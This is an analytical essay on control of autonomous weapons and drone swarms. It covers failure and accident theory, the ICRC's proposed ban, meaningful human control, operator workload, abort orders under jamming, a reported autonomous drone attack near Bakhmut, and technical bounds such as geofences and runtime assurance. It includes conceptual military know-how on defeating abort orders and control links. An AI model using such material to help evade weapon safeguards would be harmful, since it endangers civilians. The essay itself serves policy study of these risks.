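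Scharre thinks human soldiers are safer in this respect because they are idiosyncratic, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is a fair point, but people who took the same training course or received the same false intelligence report can also make the same mistake. Scharre himself supplies evidence of the limits of his argument. After American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community's culture of "trusting the system without question".

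The Patriot record also shows how much an error rate depends on the denominator. The batteries made 11 engagements in that campaign and shot down two friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Both figures are correct, so an official who wanted to reassure the public could cite only the second.

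### Scharre's argument and normal accidents

Scharre argues against autonomous weapons even while assuming that they work properly under most conditions. He compares them with similar weapons that need a person's approval for each target. He is concerned about damage potential, the harm a weapon could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it.

Scharre compares several radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a munition that circles while it searches, can look for radars over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operator may be unable to recall it. Each of these can hit only one wrong target, but a fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. The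 possible harm from the same software fault therefore depends on the weapon. If a whole fleet had the fault, large numbers of weapons could attack their own side, which Scharre calls mass fratricide.

An autonomous weapon could therefore fail less often than a human-controlled one and still be riskier. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to argue that some failures will happen however careful the designers are. Perrow claimed that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

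The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

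Swarms differ in how well they fit this theory. The imagined V2U chain is tightly coupled, since each drone acts as soon as the one ahead dives. Drones running Pasika have slack built in, because they circle until their operator orders a strike. An auction falls in between, because the drones can rerun it if they have time. Designers can loosen the coupling even if they cannot remove the complexity, though waiting may reduce the speed that made a swarm attractive.

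An accident can also be "inevitable" over many sorties but unlikely on any one of them. If the chance of an accident is one in 1,000 per sortie, the chance of at least one is 63% after 1,000 sorties and more than 99% after 5,000. Accidents are inevitable in the same sense with rifles and lorries, which armies use anyway. The important questions are how often accidents happen and how bad they are, and Scharre concedes that nobody can accurately predict the rate in complex systems. His argument therefore supports limiting the damage that one failure can do more than it supports expecting failure on a particular mission.

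Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could have specifically anticipated. But since all autonomous systems fail, a commander can foresee that some kind of harm will occur, even if she cannot foresee the particular accident that causes it.

A rival, more optimistic school of research studies high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites studies of the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, whose crews have excellent safety records operating complex, interdependent systems. These organisations defer to whoever has the most expertise, learn from failures, and centralise or decentralise authority as the situation demands. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

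The two Patriot accidents give each school some support. In the first, the system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, and the operator approved the shot. The identification equipment had already performed poorly in many exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, as an organisation that learned from its failures probably would have. The second accident looks more like the kind Perrow describes. Interference apparently created a false missile track, the operator brought the battery to "ready" without realising that this would make it fire, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 for reasons that remain unclear. After both accidents people could stop the battery, which is Scharre's main reason for keeping them involved.

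It is unclear how far swarms could repeat the carriers' success. A carrier's crew is on board and can react when something looks wrong, whereas a swarm out of radio contact has only its software. The habits of a high-reliability organisation could still help before launch and between missions, provided the army recovers enough data to learn from, which is difficult with drones that destroy themselves. *Machine Failing* also criticises applications of both theories for their limited scope, and instead examines how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to accidents.

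### When two hostile swarms meet

Premise 2 is most plausible when a swarm meets an enemy swarm. Suppose each side programs its swarm to keep one more drone near a border than the enemy has there. With no enemy present, either swarm would settle at one drone. But if both sides start with four, one swarm goes up to five, the other responds by going up to six, and so on. If each response takes two seconds, two swarms of 50 will have sent every drone in about a minute and a half. If one side had chosen "one fewer" instead, the numbers would have settled at five and four. Each side fully understands its own simple rule, but the outcome depends on both rules, and neither side can test them together because neither will share its software.

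Researchers at the Dutch defence ministry, writing in War on the Rocks, report that swarm decision-making against an adversary poses game-theoretical problems that currently have no optimal solution. An army can still use a good solution, but it can't know how good that solution is against an opponent it has never faced.

Scharre's analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10% within minutes. A mutual fund had started an automated program to sell many financial contracts as fast as possible. According to Defense One (2015), the program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken five hours. High-speed trading algorithms reacted to the sales and to one another, and prices collapsed before people could intervene. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse.

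The analogy has limits, some of which Scharre acknowledges. Researchers still dispute what caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so the crash may have happened partly because someone exploited predictable algorithms. Stock exchanges also have regulators, who can install circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015 these breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Nobody can halt a battle in this way, which makes the military case worse.

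Other differences limit the danger. A trading algorithm can place thousands of orders in a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and can usually explode only once. Two swarms can react to each other only while they are within range, and they will eventually run out of drones. An exchange between small swarms would probably end on its own, but commanders on either side could still mistake it for a deliberate attack and respond with greater force.

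That danger is greatest in a crisis, before any fighting has begun. Scharre notes that sending a fully autonomous armed drone on patrol could delegate to it the decision to start hostilities. The drone might attack a legitimate military target while its government was trying to avoid a war. Verbruggen warns that misperceptions about an unarmed swarm's purpose can also escalate a conflict. No published case shows two hostile swarms triggering each other, so the evidence for this risk is still theory and analogy.

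### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its 2021 recommendation, *Autonomous weapons*, describes these as weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because the definition covers use as well as design, the same swarm could be lawful over the sea but prohibited over a town.

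The 2026 paper changes the wording slightly, to weapons whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted or explained". A learned network that operators could predict but not explain would fail the 2021 test, which requires all three. Read strictly, the 2026 wording might not ban that network, because it could cover only weapons that people can neither understand, predict nor explain. The ICRC probably did not intend to narrow its proposal, but treaty negotiators would have to choose between the two versions.

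Its case for the ban starts from existing law, which prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. If a weapon's workings are opaque, and especially if machine learning lets it change after activation, the user may be unable to control its effects, which would make it potentially indiscriminate by nature. A commander who cannot foresee the possible strikes cannot judge whether they would be lawful.

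The ICRC argues that states need a new treaty even if such weapons are already illegal, because explicit limits would give developers and users clarity and bans work best before a weapon has spread. It cites as precedents the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers. Both banned a fairly specific device, but whether a weapon is unpredictable also depends on its user and surroundings.

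The main objection is that no weapon's effects are wholly predictable. Wind carries shells off course, and guided missiles sometimes hit the wrong thing, as in the F/A-18 case. A ban on all unpredictability would cover most of the world's arsenals. The ICRC avoids this problem with the word "sufficiently", but what the ban covers then depends almost entirely on how that word is defined. In 2021 the organisers of a UNIDIR event were still asking what level of predictability would be sufficient, and states at the UN cannot agree on whether to use the word "predictable".

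An artillery gunner cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but he knows from long experience how widely shells scatter around the aim point, so his commander can judge whether a school is too close. A swarm might meet a similar standard if its commander knew what kinds of people and objects it could strike, in what area and for how long, and how many drones a single fault could affect, even if she did not know the drones' paths. This standard would be much harder to meet if the swarm might encounter an unknown enemy swarm or if its software changed in flight. Somebody would also have to check that the commander's figures were right, and UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, the press release for Holland Michel's study, noted that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such thresholds.

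## Human control over many machines at once

Premise 3 is that people cannot correct a swarm in time after launch. This covers only part of human control, because people also influence a mission when they design the drones and when they set limits before take-off. The premise therefore counts most against swarms if control must happen during the flight, and experts disagree about whether it must.

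### In, on and out of the loop

People debating autonomous weapons often classify them by what the operator does. If a person is **in the loop**, the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval. If a person is **on the loop**, the weapon can attack by itself, but the person watches and can stop it. If people are **out of the loop**, the weapon attacks without approval and nobody can intervene. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quotes a US definition under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if its operator can override it, so a weapon with a person on the loop can still be autonomous.

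These labels work reasonably well for one missile and one target. In a swarm, the same person can hold all three positions at once. If an operator picks four vehicles for twelve drones to attack, she is in the loop for the choice of targets. The drones then divide the vehicles among themselves, and she is on the loop for that step if she can see the result and veto it. She is out of the loop for the flight paths, which the drones choose themselves. Even single weapons can be hard to label for this reason. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) points out that the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself.

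The operator's level of control can also change during flight. If a hill or a jammer cuts off four of the twelve drones, she is still on the loop for eight but out of the loop for the other four, and she may not know which four they are.

The labels also leave out how much the operator knows and how long she has to decide. An operator with a blurred picture and two seconds is as much "in the loop" as one with a clear picture and ten minutes. This is one reason campaigners and philosophers started to ask what would make human control meaningful.

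### What makes control meaningful

The campaign group Article 36 did much to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control". In a 2016 briefing it listed four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the surroundings. Someone should be able to judge and act in time, including by stepping in during an attack. And people should be accountable for what happens. Premise 3 directly challenges the third element, but even a swarm that its operators could always recall might fail the other three.

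In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control that can be met without anyone operating the system directly. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose drones are attacking a truck and a soldier beside it raises his hands in surrender. The drones' commander would want them to hold fire. If their software cannot recognize the surrender, the drones fail this condition, even if they hit trucks reliably.

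The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. A swarm could fail this condition even if everyone involved were competent. The engineers who understand the software might never learn where the army sends the swarm, and a commander who knows the town it is sent to might not understand the software.

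Both conditions are hard to meet, and tracking is especially hard to measure because a tester would need to know all the reasons that ought to count. But they do explain something the loop labels miss. A person who approves a strike without understanding the system adds very little control, possibly much less than a person who designed it well.

Other writers go further and treat control as something that many people exercise over a long period. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, distinguishes prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it arises. Prior control relies on older information, but real-time control may leave no time to think. The paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance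 and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

In examples from van Diggelen and colleagues, a guided torpedo only carries out a decision that the crew made when launching it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship has a less precise instruction, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has a vaguer one still. Somewhere along this range the machine starts making its own decisions instead of carrying out a human one, and the researchers concede that nobody can draw the boundary exactly.

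Devitt suggests formalising prior control through an "advance control directive", similar to the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders could write one before a mission, after working with the system in simulations and exercises. For a swarm, engineers might run many fast simulated missions and show the commander the range of results. The analogy has a weakness, because a doctor can notice that a patient never foresaw the present situation, while a drone's software will normally apply its instructions anyway. Devitt acknowledges that such a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

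If people can exercise control mainly in advance, a swarm might be under control even though premise 3 is true of it. Advance control works only while the earlier decisions still suit the situation, which is more likely over open sea than in a town. The ICRC does not accept planning as a substitute for intervention. It wants people to supervise the mission effectively and be able to step in and deactivate the weapon.

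### Four ways to steer a swarm

Verbruggen describes four ways to influence a swarm that is already flying. Suppose twelve drones are searching the edge of a town for rocket launchers, and their operator notices that families are sheltering in a nearby school and wants to keep the drones away from it.

The first option is to switch the swarm to a different algorithm, for example from "search" to "return home". The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on "playbooks" of tactics for this purpose, and Verbruggen expects them to be the most common method on the battlefield. But the operator can choose only from the plays the designers have provided, which may not include "search everywhere except the school". Verbruggen objects that playbooks reflect the intentions of designers rather than operators.

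She could instead change a parameter, a number or setting within the algorithm. Examples are the radius of the swarm, the distance between drones, and settings that affect how each drone votes in a swarm that decides by consensus. Reducing the radius might pull the drones away from the school, but it would also pack them closer together, and in Vicsek's model a higher density was enough to turn separate clusters into a single flock. Engineers mostly set parameters during development because the effects of changing them are hard to predict.

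A third method is to control one drone as a leader, either by flying it remotely or by sending it occasional messages, and let the others react to it. Remote flying needs a fast link and constant updates on the state of the swarm. Both approaches get harder as the swarm grows, because one drone has less influence on a hundred others than on eleven.

The last method is to change what the drones perceive around them. The operator could place a virtual predator over the school, which the drones would avoid as if it were real. She could also use virtual "pheromones", markers modelled on ants' scent trails, to direct the drones not to explore an area further. This method comes closest to what she wants, but she needs to know in detail how the swarm will respond, so Verbruggen considers it less suitable for novices.

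Most of these methods act indirectly because a decentralised swarm has no part that could receive an order for the whole group. Each drone receives a new setting, follows a leader or reacts to a virtual predator, and the group's movement results from their interactions. Engineers usually create even the plays in the playbook by adjusting the rules for individual drones until the right group behaviour appears. In a centralised swarm, however, an operator can give an order to the planner, which can turn it into instructions for each drone.

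Indirect control can still be effective. People control the temperature of a room indirectly when they set a thermostat. Researchers in DARPA's OFFSET programme built something similar for groups of small ground vehicles, which *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes:

1. The operator makes a gesture on a touchscreen to show how the group should spread out.
2. Software turns the gesture into a target distribution, a map of how densely the vehicles should cover each area.
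3. Every vehicle receives this map, and the group moves until it matches.
4. The operator watches the vehicles' positions and plots of their progress, then decides what to draw next.

The operator specifies a result, as someone setting a thermostat does, and never tells a vehicle where to go. The weak point is checking the swarm's progress towards that result. A thermostat has an accurate thermometer, but Verbruggen cites research in which operators struggle to perceive the state of a swarm. They tend to judge it by its physical appearance, which does not always indicate its performance. For example, a swarm in a neat formation may be searching very little ground.

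### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers who study human-robot interaction use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can manage. A simple estimate is:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. The formula adds one for the robot the operator is dealing with at that moment.

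If a drone can manage alone for 9 minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds, an operator can attend to 18 others in that time, so she can handle 19 in total. For her to handle 100, each drone would have to manage alone for 99 × 30 seconds, or 49.5 minutes. Many small attack drones cannot stay in the air that long.

Fan-out is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that drones need help one after another at regular intervals. If all 19 need help at once, perhaps because they reach the enemy together, the last drone waits 9 minutes. That delay may be acceptable if the drone is following a poor search pattern, but not if it is diving at a bus.

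Engineers can increase fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by making each drone more autonomous. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, notes that a highly autonomous robot loses little when neglected, but also gains less when a person intervenes. An operator may therefore be able to handle 100 drones partly because her attention makes little difference to any of them.

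The formula applies to robots that need individual attention. It need not apply to a swarm if one instruction works for the whole group. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) presents another OFFSET system, in which the operator marks regions of interest and each drone keeps adjusting its path so that the group spends the requested time in each region. The operator does not have to supervise constantly. The system worked in simulations and field tests, but the researchers had not yet tested how much mental effort it demanded from an operator who was also doing another task.

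The best-known test of that effort took place during OFFSET's final field exercise, at a US Army urban training site. Julie Adams and colleagues studied whether a single human could supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types. One swarm commander carried out missions with air and ground robots while the team collected performance data. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions, and Adams and colleagues concluded that one person could deploy such a swarm in realistic conditions.

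This is good evidence that one person can sometimes direct 100 robots. It is much weaker evidence that one person can control their use of force. The commander was a trained member of the team that had built the system, so an ordinary soldier might do worse. The robots carried no live weapons. A commander can also complete a mission without noticing every mistake, and is more likely to miss mistakes when overloaded.

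Saying that one person controls a swarm can also be misleading. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided its work into five roles over five large field experiments. A commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm. The other roles were swarm operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support personnel. This still saves a lot of labour if each small drone would otherwise need several people. But an army that cut the team to one operator could not rely on results from a team with all five roles.

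Giving operators too little work can be as harmful as giving them too much. Supervising a largely automatic system is less tiring than controlling it directly, but Verbruggen warns that supervision makes operators bored and inattentive. If they then have to take over in an emergency, they need to work out what the swarm is doing, and they may have to make decisions before they have done so.

### When an early order makes things worse

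Operators also have to judge when to give an order, since a swarm needs time to settle after each one. It sometimes performs better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence.

Suppose twelve drones have split into two groups of six that are flying back towards each other and will meet in 20 seconds. Only one group is in radio contact with the operator. If she orders a turn to the east now, only that group turns and the gap widens again. If she waits until the groups meet, the order can spread to all twelve drones. Verbruggen gives a similar example of an operator whose repeated orders to regroup break up a partly fragmented swarm even further.

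Phillip Walker and colleagues introduced the idea of neglect benevolence in 2012, in an experiment in which people guided a simulated swarm to find targets. Some participants received delayed information about the swarm, and some of those also had a display that predicted its current state. The delay made participants worse at finding targets, but the predictive display removed this effect. The researchers also found evidence of neglect benevolence, which operators used in two equally successful ways, so there was no single correct way to time orders.

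In 2015 Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues studied whether people could learn when to divert a simulated swarm from one formation to another. Participants learned to time the change close to the calculated optimum, and they did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging.

Both experiments suggest that training and good displays can reduce the problem. However, they used simulated robots without weapons or an enemy, and the right moment to give an order is easier to learn in a repeated task than in a battle. The survey of human-swarm teaming suggests that software might estimate when a swarm is ready for another order by measuring the time since the last one, how closely the robots are staying together and how well they are holding their heading.

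Verbruggen infers that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that require constant control or urgent decisions, which would rule out many military uses. This goes a little too far if the urgent decision is to stop. Drones changing formation depend on what their neighbours do, but each can independently obey an order to break off. Neglect benevolence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that operators can steer a swarm precisely at short notice, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can call it off.

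### Delay, jamming and the order to abort

An abort order has to reach the drones before they strike. Suppose a drone dives at 25 metres per second. Its picture reaches the operator half a second late, she takes two seconds to recognise a civilian car and press the button, and the order takes another half-second to arrive. The drone has then travelled 75 metres since the camera recorded the car. If its final dive was shorter than that, the order comes too late. Passing the order through a squad leader adds delay.

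The order also has to reach every drone. If each of twelve drones independently has a 95% chance of receiving it, there is a 46% chance that at least one will miss it. With 100 drones, it is almost certain that some will miss the order, and on average five will. If the operator sends the order three times and each failure is independent, the chance that any of the 100 drones misses all three falls to about 1.2%. Under jamming, the failures are no longer independent, because jamming is a common-cause failure that can block every repetition to every drone in the area.

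An abort order that reaches only some of the drones could send the rest to new targets. In a swarm designed to survive losses, drones that miss the order may treat those that leave as lost and take over their targets. An operator who recalled eleven of twelve drones could find the last one heading for the most important target on the list, which might be the one she wanted to spare. Designers can avoid this by having the drones pass the abort order to one another, or by having each drone announce that it is leaving and that its target is cancelled. But these messages can be jammed too, and an enemy who forged them could send the whole swarm home.

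Some drones cannot receive an abort order. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that, according to forensic analysis, the drone that killed three civilians at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no link to an operator, so no one could have called it off even if they had seen the civilians.

He argues that once a drone is jammed, liability can depend only on what people did before launch, and that nobody may be able to verify afterwards what the drone saw or targeted. Premise 3 is true for such missions. An automatic fallback, such as landing when contact is lost, would stop the drone without an order, but it would let the enemy end any attack by jamming, a problem that armies developed autonomous targeting largely to avoid.

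### Aegis and Patriot

Two American air defence systems show how much a weapon's design affects control over it. Aegis protects warships, and Patriot protects areas on land. Both can engage incoming missiles largely automatically, because people may be too slow.

Before each Aegis mission, commanders write a doctrine that specifies how the system may operate in particular situations. Someone must also insert a physical key before the ship can fire a missile. Patriot operators choose from several pre-programmed modes, so they have much less freedom to adapt the system to the mission. Verbruggen reports the argument that Aegis is meant to reflect the intent of the mission's commander, whereas Patriot reflects the intent of its designers and testers.

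The two Patriot accidents of 2003 killed the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. Both Patriot crews had a means of intervening but lacked a correct picture of what was happening. Article 36 and the two philosophers would both treat such a picture as part of control.

The Aegis design does not solve this problem. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain had authorised the shot. A Navy investigation found that the ship's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure misread the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

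Three accidents are too few to determine which design is safer, and the two systems face different threats. The comparison is still useful for swarms because a playbook resembles the Patriot arrangement. The commander picks from behaviours that someone else wrote, perhaps years earlier and for a different war. An Aegis-like swarm would let the commander write rules for the particular mission. This would give her more control, but she would need time and a thorough knowledge of the system, both of which a warship's crew is more likely to have than a platoon using disposable drones.

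### The ten drones near Bakhmut

The attack near Bakhmut that Alexander Kokhanovskyy described is the clearest reported case of people giving up control after launch. He told New Scientist about it at a Ukrainian embassy event in London, and other outlets repeated his account in June 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to an autonomous "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and no way to intervene.

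If this is accurate, people had only prior control, through their choice of the area, the time and the software. Nobody could have reacted to a surrendering soldier or a civilian who walked into the area. The drones would fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, but they might pass the tracing condition because the people who launched them apparently knew what the drones would do.

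There are good reasons to be cautious about the account. It comes from a single person, who claimed first-hand knowledge of the project but said his present company did not take part, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. He also has a commercial interest in autonomous drones. The journalist Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy game entrepreneur who now has a drone start-up, and introduces the claim with "If accurate".

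No recording of the attack exists. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That inspection could show that people were dead but would be weaker evidence of what had killed them, especially so close to the front line. The date is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) places the attack in 2024, while Glavcom describes it as part of Ukraine's counter-offensive, most of which took place in 2023.

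Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm, but none of these accounts describes coordination between them. If each drone searched the area by itself, they were ten separate weapons launched together. The attack would then be important for the debate about autonomous weapons, but it would not be evidence about swarms.

Ukrainian officials present the reported Bakhmut test as an exception. The defence ministry does not permit full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, although it has been discussing looser rules with drone companies. Major Danylo Polozhukhno said that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop. That may well be true, but his regiment had no part in the test, so his statement neither confirms nor refutes the report. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still more effective militarily, which would help explain why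 Ukraine did not use the method widely.

Premise 3, that people cannot correct a swarm, also needs some care here. These operators could not intervene because someone had chosen to send drones without a link. Jamming may have made that choice attractive, but the people who made it could have decided not to launch.

### Approving strikes without time to judge

An army could require a person to approve every strike and still have very little control. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If a raid lasted two minutes and all 64 interceptors needed approval in that time, the operator would have less than two seconds for each.

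In that time she can confirm that the screen shows a target, but she cannot check whether the software has identified it correctly. This may be tolerable if everything in the sky is an uncrewed attack drone, since a mistake would waste an interceptor. It would not be tolerable if friendly aircraft were nearby, as in Iraq in 2003, or if the same arrangement were used against people on the ground.

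At the UN talks, the United States delegation argued against the idea of human control itself, saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, as Firlej and Taeihagh record. It preferred the term human judgement, which people can also exercise when they design and test a weapon. The criticism is sound, but it applies only to bad approval procedures. An operator who has a minute, a clear picture and permission to refuse can catch errors that designers did not foresee.

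Records alone make it hard to tell whether an operator is evaluating each strike before approving it. If she approves 500 strikes out of 500, the software may be excellent or she may have stopped checking the targets. Trainers could find out by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many she rejects. The exercises would have to match the pace and number of drones she would face in combat, because an operator who catches every false target when she reviews one strike a minute may catch none when she reviews one every two seconds.

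Hurried approval also affects who takes the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare it with a self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to its driver on a motorway. The driver never had a fair chance to prevent the crash but becomes the scapegoat for a design fault. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which is mainly about drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) sees the same danger for swarm operators. They can remain formally responsible after they have lost any practical means to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

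Verbruggen wants people to remain fully accountable for what such weapons do, but she doubts whether it is just to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control them. If the operator had two seconds to act, a fair inquiry would also have to examine whoever decided that was enough time.

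## Bounds that limit a swarm without predicting its every move

A bound is a limit on area, time, target type or behaviour that people set before launch. It could still work when an operator has only two seconds to judge a strike and can do little to prevent a mistake, or when the radio link has failed and the operator can do nothing. The bound should hold whatever the swarm does inside it, and the developers think that as long as it does, the swarm need not be predictable there. According to premise 4, however, technical limits cannot make up for poor foresight and late correction.

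Setting a limit on a drone is easier than enforcing it. A commander can write "stay north of the river" in a mission plan, but something still has to stop a drone that heads south. Some people in the industry still treat the question of control as settled. IDGA's *embedded ai in military drones is redefining autonomy and operations* calls it a misconception that autonomous drones may behave uncontrollably, because "military autonomy is tightly constrained" by rules and mission parameters.

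### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

The most familiar bound is a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that software compares with the drone's position. It requires no forecast of the drone's path. In the earlier example of twelve drones over a square of sea, a geofence would keep them inside the square.

A time limit needs only a clock, so smoke and jamming do not affect it. It also indirectly limits the area a swarm can reach, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers at most 12 kilometres in ten minutes in still air. More importantly, it limits how much the area can change after the commander last looked at it. In ten minutes, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 900 metres, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 9 kilometres. To be sure nobody will enter the area during a ten-minute mission, the commander would need to know about everyone within those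 distances of its edge. For a two-minute mission, the distances shrink to 180 metres and 1.8 kilometres.

A limit on target type is much weaker because it depends on recognition. Suppose an area contains 4 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, and the drones' software recognises 90% of the military vehicles but mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military. On average, it will label 3.6 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones as military, so more than a third of its targets will be civilian. In a desert area containing only the 4 military vehicles, the same software would make no such mistakes. A target limit therefore works best where the area limit has already excluded most civilians.

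A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm from any fault, including one that all the drones share. The limit is simple to enforce for one drone but harder for a group. Suppose a commander authorises four attacks by a swarm of twelve, and the swarm splits into two groups that lose contact after two attacks. Each group could then carry out the remaining two, for six in total. Designers could avoid this by authorising four particular drones to make one attack each before launch. The cap would then hold without any radio link, but if the enemy shot down two of those four, the other eight could not take their places.

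### Playbooks of tested behaviours

The playbooks mentioned earlier can also limit a swarm's behavior, if the swarm can run only plays that engineers have already tested. Engineers can test ten plays far more thoroughly than an open-ended ability to make plans. A swarm limited to its playbook would also have much less room to devise the unscripted tactics that Klare fears.

However, some drones may miss the message to switch plays, so part of the swarm might keep searching while the rest flies home. Ten plays make 45 possible pairs, and the number of drones running each play can also vary, so testing every play on its own would leave many combinations untried. Designers could greatly reduce the number of combinations by having each drone switch to a single default play when it loses contact.

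A play also specifies what the drones do, not what results. "Search" is the same play over open sea and over a market, so a playbook needs an area limit as well. A play that worked in tests might not work near a front line, because the tests may have been too easy. Verbruggen reports that the few outdoor demonstrations of swarms up to 2019 assumed good communications, relied on positioning equipment outside the robots, and either simplified the surroundings or reduced the size of the swarm.

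### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Around the instructor's third call, an automatic system installed on the jets less than two years earlier rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

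*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a limit. The monitor on the F-16 only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not predict what the pilot would do or work out why he had stopped flying.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. For a drone, it would work like this:

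1. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully check, proposes the next movement.
2. A decision module checks whether that movement could take the drone to a point from which a backup could no longer keep it within its limits.
3. If the movement could not do that, it goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could, a simple baseline controller takes over and steers the drone away from the limit.
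5. In some versions, the advanced controller regains control once the drone has a comfortable margin again.

Engineers have to verify the decision module and the baseline controller, but not every decision the advanced controller might make. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after each update. They even say that a properly assured mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whichever advanced controller it has. If that is right, a swarm could carry a learned network that behaves in ways its designers did not expect and still never cross its geofence. They add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the advanced controller itself.

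Most of this research aims to protect the vehicle, for instance from collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes earlier work on cars for this focus and instead checks whether a command will let the car complete its route, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. Protecting the vehicle is even less adequate for weapons, because a monitor that stops a drone from crashing does not protect the people the drone might attack.

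### A number that must not fall below zero

The decision module needs a precise way to tell when a drone is close to breaking a limit. A control barrier function provides one by turning the limit into a quantity that must stay at or above zero. For a drone that flies straight towards a geofence, it could be:

$$h = d - \left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

Here d is the distance to the fence, v is the drone's speed, τ is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is how hard it can brake. The part in brackets is the distance the drone needs to stop, so h is the room it has to spare.

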